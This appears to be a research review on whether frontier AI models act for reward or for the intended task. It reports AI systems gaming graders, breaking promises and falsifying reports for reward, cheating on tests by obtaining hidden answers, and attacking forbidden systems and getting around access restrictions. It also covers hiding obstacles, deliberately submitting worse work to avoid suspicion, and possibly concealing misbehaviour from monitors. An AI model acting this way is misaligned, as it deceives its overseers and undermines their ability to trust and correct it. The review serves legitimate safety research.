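A second experiment, on honesty, gave the same pattern. The model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports, and its beliefs about the grader again made a small difference early in training and a large one late. This makes it less likely that the result depends on a quirk of the promise task. But the researchers tested only the first and last checkpoints, so the experiment doesn't show how the change unfolded in between. They also used only leadership as the opposing authority.

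### What the gap measures in a blend

Højmark and colleagues don't express their results as weights on two motives, but the two-weight model of choice can help to interpret them. Let w_R be the weight on what the grader rewards, w_D the weight on what the developer wants, and b a lean towards the action for any other reason. In the promise test, the log-odds of breaking the promise are then

grader wants completion: b + w_R − w_D

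grader wants honesty: b − w_R + w_D

Subtracting the second from the first removes the lean and leaves a gap of 2(w_R − w_D). For the late checkpoint, rates of 87% and 9% give a gap of about 4.2, so the reward weight exceeds the developer weight by 2.1. For the early checkpoint, rates of 40% and 24% give a gap of about 0.75, so the excess is 0.37.

Reversing only the grader's preference would have isolated the reward weight, but belief transfer makes this impossible. When both preferences are reversed, the gap depends on the difference between the weights, so their sum remains unknown.

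A blend and a weaker pure reward seeker can therefore produce the same gap. For example, three agents with a lean of −0.2 and weights (w_D, w_R) of (0, 2.1), (1, 3.1) and (3, 5.1) would all break the promise 87% of the time under one belief and 9% under the other, as the late checkpoint did. Only the first gives no weight to what the developer wants. If the grader and leadership both wanted the task finished, the first would still break its promise 87% of the time, but the second would break it 98% of the time and the third almost always. The study didn't include a condition in which the two agreed.

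The early checkpoint is just as ambiguous, because its small gap could come from two strong motives that nearly cancel out or from two weak ones. The growth of the gap shows that reward gained weight relative to leadership's wishes, but not whether w_R rose, w_D fell, or both.

The developer weight, w_D, measures deference to what the documents say leadership wants, which is only one part of a concern for the intended task. A model might keep promises because it cares about honesty, whatever its developers say they want. Such a model wouldn't become less honest on learning that leadership wanted completion, so its honesty would be part of the lean, and subtracting one rate from the other would remove it. Similarly, in the style experiments, a model may care a great deal about giving users code that works without caring at all about leadership's taste in quotation marks.

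### Whether the EU law can separate the weights

The fictional EU law could help estimate the weights separately. If its weight is about zero, the gap between the grader and EU law is roughly 2·w_R, and the gap between leadership and EU law is roughly 2·w_D. If these two gaps were 4 and 1, the weights would be 2 and 0.5, and the gap between the grader and leadership should be 3. The four authorities produce six gaps, but three of them determine the rest, so this model of choice makes three testable predictions.

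The study plots the six o3 gaps but doesn't print their values, so only a rough check is possible. If the gaps between users, leadership and EU law stay near zero, the grader's three gaps should be about equal and should rise together. All three did rise. Since users and leadership didn't fall relative to EU law, the rise seems to come from a growing reward weight, though weights already close to zero had little room to fall.

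The results of the prompt test, which the study prints for three of the pairs, are less consistent with fixed weights that add up. When the note was in the user's message, the early checkpoint favoured the grader over users by 56 points and leadership over users by at least 55. It also favoured the grader over leadership by 50 points, though the two should have been almost tied if the weights added up. The checkpoint seems to have ranked the authorities and mostly followed whichever ranked higher. With the note in the same place, GPT-5.5's gaps were smaller and came within about 10 points of adding up.

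If o3 also ranked authorities after reading the documents, a large gap might show only that it ranked the grader first and how reliably it applied that ranking. A weak second motive and a fairly strong one could then produce similar gaps. This would be a serious problem for the calculation of weights, though not for the finding that o3 became more responsive to the grader.

The prompt test also casts doubt on whether the near-zero gaps between the other authorities show indifference. The early checkpoint clearly favoured leadership over users when both preferences were in the prompt, but hardly distinguished between them when it had to recall the preferences from documents. It may have been motivated to follow leadership's wishes but not recalled them.

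### Memory and other explanations for the rise

The models' written reasoning supports this suspicion. When asked directly, every o3 checkpoint could usually say what each authority preferred, but while coding, the checkpoints mentioned almost nothing except the grader's preference. A model that remembers only the grader's preference sees no conflict over which quotation marks to use. Even a slight interest in reward could then determine its choice, and the gap would be closer to 2·w_R than to 2(w_R − w_D).

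The late checkpoint also recalled the documents more often. In the ten added evaluations, the share of solutions that mentioned a preference from the documents rose from about 1% at the early checkpoint to 11% at the late one, among the fifth of solutions with the longest reasoning. Better recall could therefore explain some of the rise in the grader's gap. Højmark and colleagues accept that it plays a part and, to check its effect, counted only solutions whose reasoning recalled a preference correctly. The average gap still rose against all three authorities, with a probability above 99%.

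This check is helpful but not decisive. It kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's solutions in each of the ten added evaluations, and none in several. It also counted solutions in which the model recalled the grader's preference but not the other authority's. A stricter check would count only solutions in which the model recalled both, but the models mentioned the other authorities so rarely that very few solutions would qualify. The honesty experiment is better evidence of a real conflict, at least in transcripts like the one where the model recalled leadership's demand and overrode it.

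Recall also depends on motive. After training on opposed documents, the leadership-pleasing version of gpt-oss-120b correctly reported EU law's preference only 27% of the time, compared with 100% when the researchers used the same documents about EU law but left out those about leadership. In 18% of the answers they examined more closely, the model recalled both preferences but gave leadership's because it reasoned that leadership would want that. So if o3 thought mainly of the grader while coding, that may be a result of its interest in reward, and correcting for recall could remove part of what the researchers want to measure.

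Other explanations had less support. The rise persisted when the researchers compared solutions with similar lengths of reasoning, and when they measured differences in percentage points instead of log-odds. The late checkpoint rated documents about all four authorities as slightly less realistic than the early checkpoint did, which counts against the idea that the rise occurred because it found documents about graders more believable than those about users or leadership. Coding may also have become more closely associated with graders in general. Højmark and colleagues suggest testing this by setting the grader against Python's official style guide, but they haven't done so.

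The models showed almost no sign of doubting the documents. An automated search of about 80,000 solutions, with manual review of those it flagged, found one case, in which one of the reward hackers wondered whether the information about grading was a red herring. The models could still have had doubts that they didn't write down, and the researchers are unsure whether the method will work on more capable models.

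### How far the results extend

Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. For a new model, a gap near zero could therefore mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the documents failed to influence it. Changes in the gap between checkpoints are more reliable evidence than the size of any one gap. If the documents about graders are more persuasive than those about leadership, that bias should favour the grader at every checkpoint, so it wouldn't explain a change between them. This reasoning is weaker if the models' response to the documents also changes during training.

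The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Longer projects, which give a model more chances to sacrifice quality for a better score, may be harder to study this way because the models already recalled the documents less reliably in complicated settings. The researchers also assumed that training on 20 million tokens of invented text changes only the intended beliefs, but they didn't compare the models' behaviour before and after on a broad range of unrelated prompts.

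Finally, the gap can't show whether a model wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. The late checkpoint may have broken its promise because it wanted a high score, or because it expected a low score to lead to changes it wanted to avoid. These motives might lead to different behavior if the grader lost its power over the model, but the experiment didn't test that condition.

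## What developers and outside testers have seen in frontier models

Training a model on opposed documents takes a lot of work, and researchers have done it with only a few models. For most frontier models, the evidence comes from their written reasoning, internal activity and behaviour. Any of these may show whether a model is aware of a grader, whether it acts on that awareness, or how strongly reward motivates it compared with the task. Most published figures concern awareness, which is the least informative of the three about motives.

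### Written reasoning about oversight

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI's Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) use "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the task's scenario. A model can metagame without deciding whether it is in training, in a test or in real use, and it can be wrong about what the grader rewards. In one transcript, a late checkpoint of o3 was told not to use code for calculations. It considered doing so anyway, then decided against it because someone would see, a reason that would no longer apply if it thought nobody was watching.

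The researchers studied part of o3's capabilities-focused training, before any safety training. In alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this training included no alignment environments. In capability tests, that share stayed at zero, but metagaming in the broader sense rose in both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise, because in a test about falsifying logs, metagaming increased steadily while reasoning length hardly changed.

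In many of the alignment tests, misbehaviour either became more common over this training or stayed at a similarly high rate. In one test, the model filled in a survey privately and then had to give a safety board a copy, which it could falsify. It reasoned about oversight and reward increasingly often during training, but it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start. Successful reward hacking in the training environments stayed very rare, so the habit of thinking about graders may have spread mostly through agreement episodes, perhaps because it helped the model work out vague requirements. The model also searched its environment for a grader more often as training progressed, which is a change in its actions as well as its reasoning.

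Safety training had very different effects on different tests:

| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming in released o3 | Misaligned actions before | Misaligned actions in released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Deliberately scoring low | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | not given | not given |

In the first test, Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether o3 learned to behave well for good reasons or stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. In the second, a high score would have stopped the model's deployment, which gave it a reason to do badly. Metagaming evidently depends on what the model stands to gain, because awareness of the test no longer rose over training when the researchers reversed this rule for the checkpoints, so that a low score would stop deployment.

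Metagaming is much rarer in real use. OpenAI confirmed it by hand in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. The rates can't be compared because they come from different models and count different units. Both also leave out any cases the automatic monitor missed.

### A reward hint against a plain instruction

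*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* comes closer to measuring a motive because it sets reward against an instruction. The prompt asks for one kind of number, while a metadata field contains a hint that an odd number earns reward. The "gaming rate" is the share of answers that follow the hint. A late checkpoint from o3's capabilities training had a higher gaming rate than both an early checkpoint and the released model across many paraphrases of the instruction.

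The model ignored the hint when the field's name suggested something bad, such as "cost" or "loss", and over training it increasingly followed the hint when the field was named "score" or "grade". This suggests that the model wasn't following the hint just because it stands out in such a short prompt. The late checkpoint also followed the hint when the researchers wrote it in an obscure programming language that is extremely hard to read, which took more effort than a fixed habit would explain.

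Next, the researchers told the model that following the hint would be misaligned and, in increasingly emphatic terms, that its developers did not want it to. The late checkpoint still sometimes followed the hint. It became somewhat more careful as the stated chance of an audit rose, but it sometimes gamed the task even when an audit was almost certain. When the prompt warned that a human would read its reasoning after any violation, the model sometimes concluded that the warning was a bluff.

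This is good evidence that reward, or something very like it, could override a plain instruction in that checkpoint. It doesn't show how much the model would sacrifice for reward, since it doesn't matter whether a number is odd or even. A model only slightly motivated by reward might follow the hint and still refuse to break a user's software.

Researchers disagreed about what kind of model would do this. One argued that only something close to a pure seeker of reward on the episode would hack so openly, because a schemer would avoid revealing itself. The reply was that the checkpoint had little reason to hide its hacking, since it had not yet been through safety training and companies don't usually carry out expensive retraining over such small misbehaviour. A model that first sought reward for the sake of some later goal could also come to rely on "get the reward" as a rule of thumb and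 seldom think about the goal. The same researcher suggested looking for training that pushes mixed models towards a type developers already know how to detect and correct. Mixed models would then be easier to manage without measuring how strong each motive is, but nobody has shown how to do this.

They also disagreed about why the released o3 gamed less. One view was that safety training had mostly worked for the right reasons, since OpenAI probably didn't train on environments like this one. The other was that o3 had partly learned to recognise alignment tests, and that it still hacked in ordinary use.

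### Internal signs of an unspoken grader

A model may not write down all of its reasoning, so Anthropic uses a natural language autoencoder, a network trained to translate another model's internal activity into short descriptions. The descriptions can be wrong, and even accurate ones show only that the model associates its situation with a concept.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 applies this method to tens of thousands of episodes from the model's reinforcement learning. The researchers translated the activity at fifty random points in each episode, and a Claude model judged whether any description referred to a grader. About 5% of episodes showed signs of awareness of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's own text had mentioned. In 0.5% of all episodes, the awareness looked "exploitative", meaning that the model seemed to be adapting its behaviour to game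 the grader. The second figure includes episodes whose prompts mentioned grading, so those episodes aren't all among the 5%. Anthropic doesn't consider either figure precise, and thinks the first may be too low because the method samples so few points.

Early snapshots of Opus 4.8 also wrote about graders openly. One was scheduling a social media post and listed what "the grader probably checks", though nothing in the task mentioned a grader. Another had to schedule a lesson for a date that had already passed, and it speculated that the grader's clock might be wrong instead of asking the user. Anthropic was concerned that the model seemed to put appearing to succeed above actually succeeding. The company saw no clear cases of this in the final model, which also made fewer misleading claims about its work than earlier models.

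Anthropic tested whether awareness of the grader affects behaviour in Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its 2026 system card divides coding environments by how easily a model could exploit the AI graders that score them. Awareness was more common in the high-risk environments, and exploitative awareness occurred almost only there. Exploitative awareness grew over training, but passive awareness that a grader existed grew more. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, puts awareness at about 24% of training episodes in high-risk environments, with 6% exploitative, compared with about 3% in real deployment. These figures are second-hand and best treated as rough estimates, but the card confirms that awareness was low in deployment.

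To test for an effect on behaviour, the researchers compared the model's internal activity on two phrases, one about writing code and one about writing code that someone will grade. They then pushed its activity away from the pattern for graded code as it worked. The model became less likely to present minor decisions as judgement calls, advertise its own good conduct, or declare that it had followed the user's instructions. The part of its reward that depended on such behaviour also fell. The main content of its solutions seemed about the same, although the researchers did not measure this, and they saw no serious increase in misaligned behaviour.

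So the model did act on its awareness of graders, at least in how it presented its work. This is weak evidence of how strong the motive is. A sentence advertising the model's honesty does the user almost no harm, so a model motivated a hundred times more by the task than by reward might still add it. Anthropic also reports no direct evidence on whether awareness of graders leads a model to learn to exploit them more generally. Researchers could test this directly by strengthening the model's representation of the grader and checking whether it hacks more.

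When the researchers rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, these habits became rarer but awareness fell only modestly. Features of the training prompts therefore seem to trigger some of the habits directly, not only through awareness.

### Cheating in tests and in simulated work

METR, an independent tester of AI models, estimates the length of the tasks that a model can complete half of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. It used more than 100 software tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had run with the same software, though it gives no figure. METR counts an attempt as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. The model sometimes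 obtained hidden tests or material containing the expected answer.

The cheating made the measurement almost meaningless. METR estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol can complete tasks of about 11 hours if cheating attempts count as failures, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. Discarding those attempts gives an estimate of 71 hours, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours because no data remain for several of the long tasks. The cheating evidently mattered most on the tasks that were hardest to complete honestly, where a hack also gains the most.

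These results show that the models often cheated, but not why. A model motivated to finish its assignment by any means would cheat on the same tasks as one motivated to get a high score. METR also thinks the wording of the prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR did not change its conclusions as a result.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, behaved much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that used some of the hardest problems in a cybersecurity benchmark, with a second answer planted in a nearby system that was off limits. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden system in 55.4% of attempts. Astra never did, and it solved the real problem in 1.3% of attempts. In another test, where the models met a warning or an access restriction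 during office work, Sol looked for a way around it 64% of the time and Astra 19%.

These are conflicts between finishing a task and respecting a limit. They also put the task in conflict with reward, but only if the model expects the forbidden route to score well. OpenAI penalises cheating and unauthorised actions in training. A reward seeker that had learned this would leave the planted answer alone, just as a model that respected the limit would. Astra's clean record could therefore come from a weaker interest in reward, a stronger concern for what users allow, or better knowledge of what graders penalise.

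OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Sol and Astra, using simulated tools. An automatic monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without asking, in 73 of Sol's runs (0.135%) and 34 of Astra's (0.063%). Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the runs where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that Astra behaved better only because it noticed the test, but it can't rule out awareness that didn't appear in its reasoning.

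OpenAI now separates metagaming, in which a model reasons about oversight, from "oversight gaming", in which it also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test is meant to measure. Another AI model classifies each case by reading the written reasoning, so a label of oversight gaming doesn't establish that the reasoning caused the action. Astra did more of both than Sol in some tests and less in others, and its metagaming rose slightly over training.

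The newest models continue this mixed pattern. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, covers "blocker deception", in which a model fails to mention an obstacle to its work, such as a missing file. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol did this more often than GPT-6 Astra in two tests. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated. Anthropic likewise found that Claude Sonnet 5 expressed awareness of evaluation in writing much more than earlier models did, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. For Google's models, the most relevant evidence is still from Gerson and Aditya's games, in which Gemini 3 Pro cheated more than o3 and GPT-5. Those games also varied how much a model lost by playing fairly, which none of these system-card tests did.

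### Four readings of the same behaviour

A blend of task and reward is only one explanation for this. A model may instead want its work to *look* successful to whoever will judge it, whatever score it gets. It may have a patchwork of habits that happened to earn reward in training. Or it may be trying to do what it thinks the tester wants. Psychologists have a similar problem with human volunteers, who pick up cues about a study's purpose, called demand characteristics, and change their behaviour to suit.

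The date-counting function shows how the four readings differ. In the first case below, the leap-year test is faulty. In the second, the grader openly gives more reward for an unfinished function. In the third, the developers explain that they want the function to follow the real calendar, but that the faulty test still counts towards the score.

| Reading | Faulty test | Reward for unfinished work | After the explanation |
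|---|---|---|---|
| Blend of task and reward | Adds the special-case line if the reward outweighs the harm | Leaves the function unfinished if the reward is large enough | Still adds the line, unless it had misunderstood the task |
| Wish to appear successful | Adds the line and reports that everything works | Finishes it, since unfinished work looks bad | Adds the line only if it expects nobody to object |
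| Kludge of habits | Adds the line if similar tests were common in training | Probably finishes it, as usual | Changes little |
| Guess about the tester | Depends on what it thinks the test is for | Depends on what it thinks the offer is for | Writes correct code, if it believes the explanation |

The toy environment is the strongest evidence against habits as a complete explanation, at least for late o3. A habit formed on coding tasks wouldn't lead a model to decode an obscure message and then return the wrong kind of number. A wish to appear successful to the user doesn't explain this well either, because the user could see at once that the number was wrong. Højmark and colleagues' experiment on o3 also counts against pure habit, since the model's coding style changed to match what it believed the grader preferred.

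Habit is a more plausible explanation for the way Claude models present their work, because editing the prompts changed the presentation much more than it changed the models' awareness of the grader. Some users also report that when they ask a model to stop overstating its success, it agrees and then keeps doing it, which a model that wanted to please them would not do. Yudelson and Ivanov reached a similar conclusion about the models they trained to hack, which tried familiar exploits and gave up when these failed.

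A wish to appear successful could explain the behaviour of the early snapshots of Opus 4.8 and the failures to mention a missing file. The most striking case is in an Anthropic system card that Højmark and colleagues cite. A Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model motivated only by the highest score would have submitted the perfect solution. But a model that expected to lose its reward if caught would also have held back, so even this case doesn't cleanly separate a wish to appear successful from a wish for reward.

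o3's guesses about what the tester wanted explain some of its odder behaviour. The researcher who defended the toy environment said the model often talked itself into misbehaving after reasoning that the developers wanted to see how "cunning" it was. A model that was only trying to oblige should have followed clear instructions, but the late checkpoint sometimes ignored them. It may not have believed them, though, because it doubted almost everything it was told about oversight. Where the task plainly forbade the strategy, GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating is harder to explain as a guess about what METR wanted.

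Most of these observations are consistent with a blend of motives, but they don't rule out other explanations. Late o3 gamed less when audits were more likely, and Astra went around some restrictions but respected most of them. A pure reward seeker that was unsure about the grader would also behave this way, and so would a model that switched between motives. The evidence for a blend would be stronger if a model gave up reward more readily as the damage to the task grew, with its beliefs about the grader held constant. None of the tests described here varied the damage in this way. Different explanations may also be right in different contexts, as with the model that behaved well in chat after safety training but badly in agentic work.

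### Why these rates are not weights

Developers choose most conflict episodes because they expect the model to misbehave in them. OpenAI picked the hardest cybersecurity problems for its planted-answer test and selected coding tasks likely to provoke dishonest reports. In another test, an agent finds a message board full of improper instructions, and OpenAI repeatedly revised this test until the agent showed the behaviour OpenAI was looking for. Rates from such tests are useful for comparing two models, but they don't show how often either model would put reward first in ordinary work.

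Rates from ordinary work are hard to interpret because nobody knows how many tasks gave the model a reason to misbehave. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 0.135% would fit a model that misbehaved whenever it had a reason to, if only one task in 740 gave it one. It would also fit a model that misbehaved in 1% of the tasks that gave it a reason, if 13.5% of tasks did. The second model would be much more restrained than the first. To tell them apart, developers would have to count the episodes in which the model could have used a hack but didn't.

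The models researchers have examined most closely also differ from the ones people use. The o3 checkpoints had no safety training. The 5% figure for Opus 4.8 is an average over training. The detailed study of grader awareness in Fable 5 and Mythos 5 used a version that differed from the final model in important ways. Later training may have weakened the interest in reward, confined it to some contexts or made it harder to see. OpenAI says Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning.

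A decline in visible misbehaviour is therefore ambiguous. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR added that it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection. Outside testers would need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell real improvement from concealment, and testing the finished model before release can't give them that access.
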